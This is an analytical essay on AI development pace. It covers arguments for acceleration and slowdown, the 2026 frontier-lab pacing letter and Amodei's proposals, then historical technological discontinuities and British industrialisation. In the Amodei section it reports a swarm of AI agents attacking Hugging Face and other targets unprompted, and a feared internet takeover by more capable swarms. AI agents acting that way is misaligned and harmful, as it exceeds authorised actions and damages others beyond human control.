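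The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, objected to the word "continuous". In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), it explains that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data. Such a trend can be smooth and still steep. At Epoch's rates, effective compute grows almost fourfold every six months without any jump, and a company may still be studying one model when the next is ready.

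By June 2026 OpenAI's leaders expected the trend to get steeper. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. They thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and that researchers would need its help with alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. They also wanted an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when necessary. The plan therefore depends on governments creating that organisation before OpenAI automates its research.

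### Speed without a leap

Andreessen and the effective accelerationists have an argument for speed that does not depend on a sudden leap. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and he compared holding back a life-saving AI to murder. If AI will help doctors save more patients each year, then delaying it by a year means some people will die who would have lived, even if the improvement is small.

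The discounting from the earlier examples gives the same result. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, delaying every benefit of a technology by one year reduces their total present value by about 9 per cent. This is true whether the benefits come in one leap or build up over a century, although a leap changes which years the loss falls in.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped start effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, sees life and civilisation as a physical process that captures and uses more and more energy. He thinks people should help this process along rather than try to control it from above. The movement's founders also look forward to a technological singularity, which sounds like a leap. But they believe growth is good in itself, which would make faster growth better even without a singularity.

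Their case depends on the risks being small, or at least no smaller after a delay. Suppose AI carries a 20 per cent risk of destroying all its benefits. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk below 12 per cent. At 2 per cent, a more common rate for very long-term decisions, it need only cut the risk to about 18 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero will never find the delay worthwhile.

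Amodei expects many of the same benefits as Andreessen. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down, because he thinks the danger is large and more time would reduce it.

### Expecting rapid progress and asking for delay

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On his weblog, Willison counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a rival company. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

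The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could easily predict how much this would speed up progress. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace. They didn't ask for a pause, and their request was much smaller than the one in a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, whose signatories wanted to prohibit superintelligence altogether.

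People can ask for such tools without agreeing on when to use them, which may be why so many signed. Asking for tools also avoids asking any company to stop first. Anthropic had said in June that one company pausing alone would only change who was ahead. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would need several leading companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the racing models, and the signatories were asking for a way to check. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

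Some politicians wanted quicker action. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website in early September (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pace immediately and to cooperate until safety work had clearly overtaken the race for more capable systems.

Amodei published his essay later that month. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked several targets without being asked to, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, and cause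 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its safety work. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult.
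- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about those dangers. He wrote that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

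This matters for Altman's argument for hurrying. In 2023, a month of research with later models could plausibly have been worth many times a month with the models then available. If researchers can already learn most of what they need from current models, the ratio may be less than 1.8, in which case a three-year pause would be worthwhile even with the 74-fold jump. Amodei doesn't prove that the ratio is so low, and he has an interest in believing that his company was right to build the models first. But researchers can now study deception and unauthorised attacks in real systems, which they could hardly do in 2023.

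Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also endorsed it. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them might prevent some misuse, but it would not prevent accidents inside the companies, where the July attack began. It would also create another kind of overhang, because the public could not adapt to the hidden improvements before a company released them all at once.

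Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice the American lead supports that suspicion, and a rival that is behind has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it behind.

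Karpf raises a similar problem within the industry. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think AI companies should be allowed to police themselves. Outside evaluators would make it harder for a company to break its promises, but they wouldn't settle who decides how fast AI may be developed.

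Amodei moved towards that view in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. The laws would also set the pace of the most advanced development and impose speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself without people. He still rejected a complete halt, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he thinks people can build it safely.

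He also defended Anthropic's decision to compete. He argued that a careful company that leads the field can push its rivals to adopt its safety practices, though he admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and so encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though with less influence. Anthropic is right only if the extra influence from leading reduces the danger by more than Anthropic's own speed increases it. Neither Amodei nor his critics have measured either effect.

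## How often has technology jumped far ahead of its trend?

The arguments for hurrying and for waiting both depend partly on how often sudden leaps happen. AI Impacts, the group that measured the Atlantic telegraph's jump in message speed, spent about five years looking for similar jumps in other technologies. In 2020 Grace reported the results for 37 or 38 technological trends (she gives both numbers), including ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once.

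### How the study measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends. Some came from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora or hoping for a reward, and others came from searching Google Images for steep graphs. For each technology, the researchers looked for a natural measure with historical data, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) lists about fifty cases they never finished, including the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser.

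For each new record, they estimated the previous rate of progress, usually by assuming either a straight line or an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year. As with the telegraph, they converted the gain into years of progress at the old rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 is a gain of 200, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years.

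A jump is "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. It is "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record clearly departed from an established trend. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in record heights, but it isn't one of the ten events, presumably because that trend was so erratic. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

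Explosives have a steadier record. One measure of an explosive is how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years this figure rose from around 0.5 to 2, doubling about every 500 years. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, a rise of roughly eleven more doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years. Rounding probably accounts for most of the difference. The study's data seem to run from about 800 to 1942, more than 1,100 years, and the best explosive before the bomb was less than twice as powerful as TNT, so the old trend was slower than the round numbers imply. The assumed shape of the trend matters much more than the rounding. On a straight line, the round numbers above would give about three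 million years, because explosives had gained only 1.5 points in a thousand years. The jump is enormous on any of these assumptions, but its size in years is only a rough estimate.

### What the study found

The table lists the ten large and robust events, with sizes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020.

| Event | Year | Measure | Size in years |
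|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second working Atlantic cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
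| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in a trend, although a trend had only about a one in a thousand chance of a jump in any given year.

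The last two figures measure different things. Suppose a measure rises by one point a year for 86 years and also gains 14 points in a single day. A forecaster who predicts every year that no jump will come is wrong only once. But the jump covers 14 of the 100 points gained, so the chance that the measure will reach a given level through a jump is 14 per cent.

All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers set out to find jumps. People had suggested most of the technologies because they seemed sudden, and the researchers chose measures that a sudden advance should have affected. AI Impacts therefore treats 32 per cent as a loose upper bound for similar trends. It may have missed some jumps, since it studied certain trends for only part of their history, but this is unlikely to outweigh the bias from selecting for sudden advances. Grace expects many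 small errors in the data, though she would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

### Crossing a threshold

Four of the ten events were faster ways to get a message, a person or a weapon across the Atlantic. Such measures leave out any machine that can't yet cross the whole ocean, however good it is in other ways.

The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles, so aeroplanes became faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for Atlantic crossing speed. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland, and the record rose to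 reflect all those gains at once. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) gives their average speed as 106 knots, about four times that of the fastest liner. The record for aeroplane speed had no such jump in 1919. Between 1903 and 1976, it jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend only once, in 1956.

The intercontinental missile had even less chance of arriving gradually. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels

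range = speed² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, the missile needs a speed of about 5,000 metres per second. Its forward speed over the ocean is then about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's own estimate of 7,000. The record for an aircraft crossing was 288 knots, set in 1945.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the jump would have been less than a century of progress only if the missile had flown slower than 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. The first missile to cross an ocean therefore had to be far ahead of the trend, unless aircraft were almost as fast by then. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, probably averaged about 10,000 knots.

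Grace argues that people could have foreseen this jump by following rockets and aircraft separately. German V-2 rockets reached an altitude of 85 kilometres in 1942 and nearly 175 kilometres in 1944, so rockets were clearly improving fast. A forecaster could have concluded that weapons would cross the ocean much faster once rockets had the range, but could only have guessed the date.

Nuño Sempere, who did some early checks for the project, seems to disagree. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he looks at the time needed to travel round the world and argues that nobody could have predicted rockets from steady gains in ship speed. Both views can be right, because a forecaster has to watch the technologies that are catching up as well as the leading one.

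### New physics and one man's ship

Nuclear weapons jumped far ahead of the trend in explosive power because they use a different source of energy. Chemical explosives rearrange atoms, while nuclear weapons split their nuclei, which releases vastly more energy for the same weight. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, and some people who expect an intelligence explosion compare it to that threshold. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the analogy concerns how quickly a single pile of nuclear material goes from inert to highly reactive, not how much more powerful bombs became between 1940 and 1945.

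Money as well as physics may have contributed to the jump, since the United States spent roughly 1 per cent of a year's GDP on the atomic bomb. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of a jump attracted the money. Small yearly budgets make little sense if a bomb needs a huge outlay before it works at all.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, also jumped ahead of their trend after a discovery in basic science. The record working temperature was about 4 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 and still below 30 in the early 1980s. The accepted theory seemed to rule out going much higher, so few people could have predicted the jump from the trend. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, a copper-based ceramic reached 35 kelvins in 1986 and a related one reached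 93 the next year. At the old rate of 0.41 kelvins a year, the second step alone would have taken 140 years.

The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but building it required no scientific discovery. Grace's best explanation is that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship would be a good idea. Its owners never filled the holds, and it lost money for years before a new company used it to lay the 1866 telegraph cable. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

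The size of the Great Eastern's lead over the trend is uncertain. AI Impacts had no full record of ship sizes, so it used Royal Navy warships as a stand-in. Their growth followed a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve instead of an ordinary exponential, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early. Sempere's estimate of about 40 years uses length instead of weight or capacity. He also counted the years until someone built a longer ship, whereas AI Impacts counted the years the old trend would have needed to reach the ship's size, so their results could easily differ.

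The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, compared with about one mile for the previous record that AI Impacts found. But the shells were small, the barrels wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Engineers might have been able to build one much earlier if anyone had wanted it.

### Features jump more than overall value

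The Paris Gun fits a wider pattern. AI Impacts separated features, which are good to have but aren't the main point of a technology, from measures of how well the technology does its job or what it is worth overall. Ship size and a gun's firing rate, for example, are product features. The table compares product features with all other measures, counting every jump of ten years or more, whether or not it was robust.

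| | Product features | All other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trends | 16 | 22 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 13 | 7 |
| Jumps per trend | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Jumps of a century or more, per trend | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The ratio of 4.6 to 0.7 probably exaggerates the difference. Four overlapping records of building height and two of warship size seem to account for at least half of the 73 jumps in product features, and the warship jumps disappear if the steeper curve is used as the trend. A fairer comparison is the share of trends with at least one jump, which is 81 per cent for product features and 32 per cent for the rest. AI Impacts also had only three measures of overall value and found no jumps in them, but the data were so poor that it could have missed some.

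Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern. An engineer can improve one feature a great deal by giving up others, as the builders of the Paris Gun did, but such a trade adds much less to overall value. Nuclear weapons show the difference even without such a trade. In 2014 dollars, making one of the first bombs cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development, while TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. So one of the largest jumps in the study was no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay on the same question, compares the cost of killing people instead and estimates that nuclear bombing had become about ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950.

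Attention may also make progress smoother. Passenger lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner across the Atlantic, and the record rose in many small steps. When aeroplanes took over, people seem to have cared less about the record, and it rose in larger steps. AI Impacts calls this weak evidence. If the pattern holds more widely, jumps should be rarer in measures that many well-funded teams are trying to improve.

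### What tends to follow a jump

Progress often stayed faster after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. So at least fourteen of the twenty trends with a jump also had a sharp change, compared with at most one of the eighteen without. Explosives, for example, had reached 4,500 times the power of TNT by 1945 and 5 million times by 1960, another ten doublings in fifteen years.

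Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. The method may create part of it, because a speed-up in progress can look like a sudden jump when records are sparse. Suppose a measure has been rising by one point a year and begins to rise steadily by ten. If the next record comes two years later, it will be 20 points higher, which is 18 more than the old trend predicts. That would count as an 18-year jump under this method, even though no sudden jump occurred.

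A jump is some reason to expect more fast progress, but a poor guide to how long that progress will last. AI Impacts calculates that the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvins a year after the ceramics arrived, nearly fourteen times the old rate. By 1993 the record at ordinary pressure had passed 130 kelvins. If it had kept rising by 5.7 kelvins a year, superconductors would have worked at room temperature by the early 2020s. Instead, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the record stayed at about 133 kelvins for more than thirty years, until researchers raised it to about 150. Other materials have come close to room temperature, but only under extreme pressure.

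### Famous inventions that left no clear jump

Penicillin transformed medicine, so AI Impacts looked for its effect on syphilis, one of its main early uses. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. They already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin does not seem to have been much more effective in patients who completed their treatment. Penicillin was far less unpleasant, so more patients probably completed treatment, but the study had no good data on that improvement.

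The printing press made books much cheaper, but the price had already fallen by a similar amount when paper replaced parchment. The number of books produced each century rose above its trend after printing began, though not by much more than it had in nearby centuries. Printing had a clearer effect on the growth rate, as the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which separated cotton fibres from their seeds, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are too poor to be sure. American cotton production was growing just as quickly before the gin. An invention can matter a great deal without causing a jump in anything that historians recorded. The study also found no jump of ten years or more in its two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in recognising images.

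### Other attempts to count

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. For *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and read mainly their Wikipedia entries. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 per cent of the list. Sempere's *Added techprior database* (2020) records these judgements. For example, he counted aviation as a big jump on the grounds that the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them.

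Sempere's 24 per cent and AI Impacts' 32 per cent measure different things. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study explained that its 32 per cent was the share of strong candidates that were confirmed on close examination. Sempere had estimated the share of all technologies that would be strong candidates. The two lists had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had confirmed large, robust jumps in three of them. If the same share of Sempere's 12 strong candidates were confirmed, four or five of his 50 technologies would have such jumps. Sempere assumed that a third of the candidates would be confirmed, and concluded that about one technology in ten has a large, robust jump at some point.

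He also thinks the test for robustness is too strict, because it excludes real jumps that are poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after the arrival of printing. But his method relies on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles, and he admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many. The two studies agree that jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare, though neither can support a precise rate.

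Sempere raised his estimate for AI to about 30 per cent, partly because of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released that year. He said he had no principled method for the adjustment. Readers replied that GPT-3 had continued a known trend.

Grace herself asked what a more random sample of trends would show. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) have since used patents to estimate rates of improvement for a much wider range of technologies. Their data could supply the unselected list that AI Impacts lacked, but someone would still have to collect each technology's history, because an average rate doesn't show whether progress was steady or came in one jump.

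One of Sempere's readers objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, researchers can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. The reader thought it would be more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond. For example, European shipbuilders could follow the growth of large ships year by year, but the Aztecs encountered them suddenly.

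## Did past economic transformations come suddenly or gradually?

Some economists have described sudden leaps in whole economies as well as in single technologies. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) described a "take-off", a decade or two in which a country overcomes its old obstacles to growth, after which it keeps growing. Walt Rostow, an American economic historian, wanted to offer poor countries an alternative to Marx and subtitled the book "A Non-Communist Manifesto".

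During a take-off, investment rises from about 5 per cent of national income to 10 per cent or more. New industries reinvest much of their large profits in new plant. Their workers need goods and services from other businesses, which also grow. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783, Japan's to the last quarter of the nineteenth century, and India's and China's to the 1950s.

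Doubling the investment rate can greatly speed up growth in income per person. Suppose a country needs 3 units of new equipment and buildings to produce 1 more unit of output a year, and its population grows by 1.5 per cent a year. If it invests 5 per cent of its income, output grows by about 1.7 per cent a year, so income per person barely rises. If it invests 10 per cent, output grows by about 3.3 per cent a year and income per person doubles in about forty years. Richer people can also save more, so the country should soon be able to pay for its own investment.

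### The case for a big push

That last step appealed to supporters of foreign aid. If a country needs outside money only until it takes off, donors can give a lot quickly and then stop. Rostow suggested they could stop after ten to fifteen years. He also had some influence on American policy as an adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, according to a profile on the HET Website.

In *Reliving the 50s*, Easterly (2006) describes how the idea returned in 2005, when the United Nations, the British government and the World Bank all called for a "big push" of aid. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, a leading supporter, gave the example of a road that is half impassable. Repairing the bad half doubles the length of usable road but much more than doubles the road's value. If a whole economy works like that, a little aid achieves almost nothing, and poor results may only mean that donors gave too little.

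William Easterly, a critic of large aid programmes, tested the theory on growth figures going back before 1820. He counted a take-off when annual growth in income per person rose from near zero (between −0.5 and 0.5 per cent) to above 1.5 per cent and stayed there. Of today's rich countries, only Japan met that test. Growth in the others rose gradually. Their median growth rate was 0.2 per cent a year before 1820, 0.8 per cent from 1820 to 1870 and 1.3 per cent from 1870 to 1913, and it reached 2.8 per cent only after 1960.

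Five of the 44 developing countries with long records also took off: Hong Kong, India, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. This list depends a good deal on the cut-offs. China did not qualify because its growth before 1950 was −0.6 per cent, slightly too low to count as stagnation. With looser limits on initial growth and a higher threshold for later growth, China, Indonesia, Taiwan and Vietnam qualified, but Hong Kong, India and Singapore did not. Take-offs were rare under either definition, and no country that took off had both high aid and high investment.

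Incomes in the poorest countries generally grew too. Between 1950 and 2001, income per person grew 2.25-fold in the fifth of countries that were poorest in 1950, compared with 2.47-fold in the rest. In 1951 the World Bank's first mission, to Colombia, called for an attack on every front to break the "vicious circle" of poverty. Colombia's income per person had already grown by 1.6 per cent a year over the previous half-century, and it grew by 1.7 per cent a year over the next.

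Large spending often failed to start growth in economies that weren't growing. From 1970 to 1994, 22 African governments spent $342 billion on public investment and received $187 billion in aid, but their income per person did not grow. Donors may send more money to countries already in trouble, so this doesn't prove that aid was useless. South Korea and Taiwan also received a great deal of American aid in the 1950s, but Easterly points out that many countries received as much without taking off.

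Short bursts of growth are much more common. Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik looked for episodes since the 1950s in which growth rose by at least two percentage points for eight years or more, and found over eighty, most of which did not last. Rostow was right that poor economies can speed up suddenly, but the growth rarely sustained itself as he expected.

### How fast did Britain grow?

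Britain was the first country to industrialise, and Rostow's theory depended heavily on it. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British national income that showed growth rising sharply around 1800. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley reworked the figures and found much slower growth. Joel Mokyr's *Editor's Introduction* to a book on the Industrial Revolution lists the estimates side by side, in per cent a year.

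| | Income per person, Deane and Cole | Income per person, Crafts | Industrial output, Deane and Cole | Industrial output, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.9 | – |

The average British income doubled between 1760 and 1830 according to Deane and Cole's figures, but rose by only a quarter according to Crafts's. Harley's figures for industrial growth are close to Crafts's, at 1.6 per cent a year from 1770 to 1815 and 3.2 per cent a year from 1815 to 1841.

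Part of the break in the older estimates came from how Deane and Cole built their index. They had few direct records of eighteenth-century output, so they used population to stand in for farming and services, and foreign trade to stand in for much of manufacturing. Harley, in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History*, points out that the index speeds up in the 1780s and 1790s because trade did. Crafts (2019) explains that for the early nineteenth century they corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index. But their finding that investment had risen gradually over some seventy years already counted against Rostow.

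Other historians thought the revision had gone too far. Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices had fallen faster than Crafts and Harley assumed, so the same sales represented more cloth. He estimated that the whole economy grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 1760 and 1801, rather than about 1 per cent. Population grew by about 40 per cent in those years, so income per person would have risen by about 25 per cent on Cuenca's figures and 6 per cent on the lower ones. Crafts and Harley replied that his estimates made cotton an implausibly large share of industry in 1770.

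Newer data have mostly supported the lower estimates. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, used yearly estimates for England from 1270 to 1700 and for Britain from 1700 onwards. Income per person hardly grew before 1663. It then grew by 0.84 per cent a year until 1707, by 0.27 per cent until 1822, and by 1.03 per cent after that. They chose these dates partly by looking at the graph, though they checked that nearby dates fitted less well.

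On these figures, growth in the late seventeenth century was nearly as fast as growth after 1822, and it was slow during most of the classic Industrial Revolution. The later growth stands out because it continued while the population was rising quickly. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) reviews more recent research and again finds a gradual acceleration and no take-off.

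### What the averages hide

Many people who lived through the Industrial Revolution thought they were seeing something extraordinary. Patrick Colquhoun, a Scottish merchant and statistician, wrote that nobody could contemplate the progress of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, argue that he was right and that national averages are a poor way to look for such a change.

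Wool is their clearest example. British output of woollen cloth rose by 150 per cent over the eighteenth century, or less than 1 per cent a year, while Yorkshire's share rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent. If national output at the start of the century is set at 100, it rose to 250. Yorkshire's output rose more than sevenfold, from 20 to 150, and the rest of the country's rose from 80 to 100, so clothiers in Yorkshire and Devon would have described the century very differently.

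Berg and Hudson also doubt the averages. The estimates leave out whole industries, such as chemicals and engineering, and rely on burial records that seldom give the occupations of women and children, who did much of the new factory work. New products are also hard to include. Early machines broke down and new workers had to learn, so productivity could have stayed low while firms changed a great deal, as in the productivity J-curve.

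They also reject the usual division between a modern sector and a traditional one. Cotton firms spun yarn with steam power and sent it to people who wove it by hand at home. In Yorkshire, small woollen producers jointly built mills. Peter Stubs of Warrington kept an inn, brewed beer and made files, using the dregs from his barrels to strengthen the steel.

These are good reasons to think the estimates miss some growth. Crafts later found that industrial workers' productivity had grown faster than he and others believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than the older accounts claimed. But even an accurate national average can be low while one industry is changing very fast.

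Suppose a new sector produces 5 per cent of a country's output and grows by 10 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 0.5 per cent. Total growth is each sector's growth multiplied by its share of output:

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 1 per cent a year.

The table shows what happens if both sectors keep growing at the same rates.

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sector's share of output (%) | 5 | 11 | 24 | 44 | 66 |
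| Growth of total output (% a year) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 6.8 |

Total growth nearly triples in twenty years, although neither sector's growth speeds up. Someone working in the new sector sees a revolution from the start, but a statistician tracking the total may not notice it for a decade or more. Much of the disagreement over Britain comes from whether people look at the new sectors or the total. Cotton output grew by 7.6 per cent a year from 1760 to 1800, while leather, an older and larger trade, grew by 0.6 per cent.

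Britain's growth never reached 7 per cent, because new industries slow down as they get bigger. Growth in cotton consumption halved after 1800, from 10.8 to 5.4 per cent a year. The table also values goods at fixed prices, but cotton cloth became much cheaper, so its share of spending rose less than its share of the quantity bought.

Mokyr concludes from similar arithmetic that a sudden change in the growth of a whole economy is mathematically impossible. That is true only if the new technology starts in a small sector that grows moderately. A sector that produced 5 per cent of output and doubled every year would immediately add five percentage points to total growth. A technology that improved every industry at the same time could also raise total growth quickly, but electricity and computers, the closest examples, took decades to spread.

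### Large inventions and small steps

The same disagreement appears in theories of technical change. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that economies develop in leaps, because small improvements to an old technology don't add up to a new one. He wrote that a country could keep adding mail coaches and never get a railway. He also expected innovations to arrive in swarms. In his account, the first entrepreneurs show that a new method works, imitators rush in and cause a boom, and older firms then fail.

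Mokyr's 1990 book *The Lever of Riches* gives both leaps and small steps a role in technological progress. He distinguished macroinventions, which are radical new ideas with no clear precedent, from microinventions, which are small changes that make existing techniques cheaper and better. Macroinventions are rare, and he thought economic conditions did little to explain when they came. Microinventions respond more to prices and demand, and they account for most gains in productivity. The two kinds depend on each other, because improvements to an old idea eventually run out and a new idea usually works badly at first.

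Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was a new kind of machine, but it burned roughly 40 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, so few people used it away from coal mines. Over more than a century, John Smeaton, James Watt and the mining engineers of Cornwall cut that to under 4 pounds, gradually making the engine more useful. Its invention was more sudden, though Denis Papin and Thomas Savery had already experimented with steam.

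In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson used company records to follow American airlines, cement makers and minicomputer makers from the beginning of each industry to about 1980. They measured the capacity of the best aircraft, the output of the largest cement kiln and the speed of the fastest minicomputer. In all three industries, a few large jumps interrupted long periods of small improvements.

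Some jumps made firms' existing skills more valuable, and established firms usually introduced these. The DC-3 airliner of the 1930s, for example, was far better than earlier aircraft, but airlines could fly it with much the same knowledge. Other jumps, such as the rotary kiln that replaced upright cement kilns in the 1890s, made old skills worthless. New firms usually introduced these, and the industry became less stable afterwards. After both kinds of jump, demand became harder to predict, and the firms that moved first grew faster than others. The study suggests that established firms have reason to welcome some leaps and fear others of the same size, though a handful of jumps in three industries is not much evidence for a general rule.

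Daniel Levinthal thought that many apparent leaps happened when an existing technology moved into a new market. In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998), he compared this to the way a new species forms when a few animals settle in a different habitat. His main example was radio. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz built equipment to detect electromagnetic waves in a laboratory. Guglielmo Marconi used much the same equipment to send telegraph signals, and he worked on increasing its range because his customers were ships. To send speech, engineers then had to develop a continuous-wave transmitter. They could already send voices by radio by 1920, so broadcasting needed little new equipment, but it created an industry within a few years.

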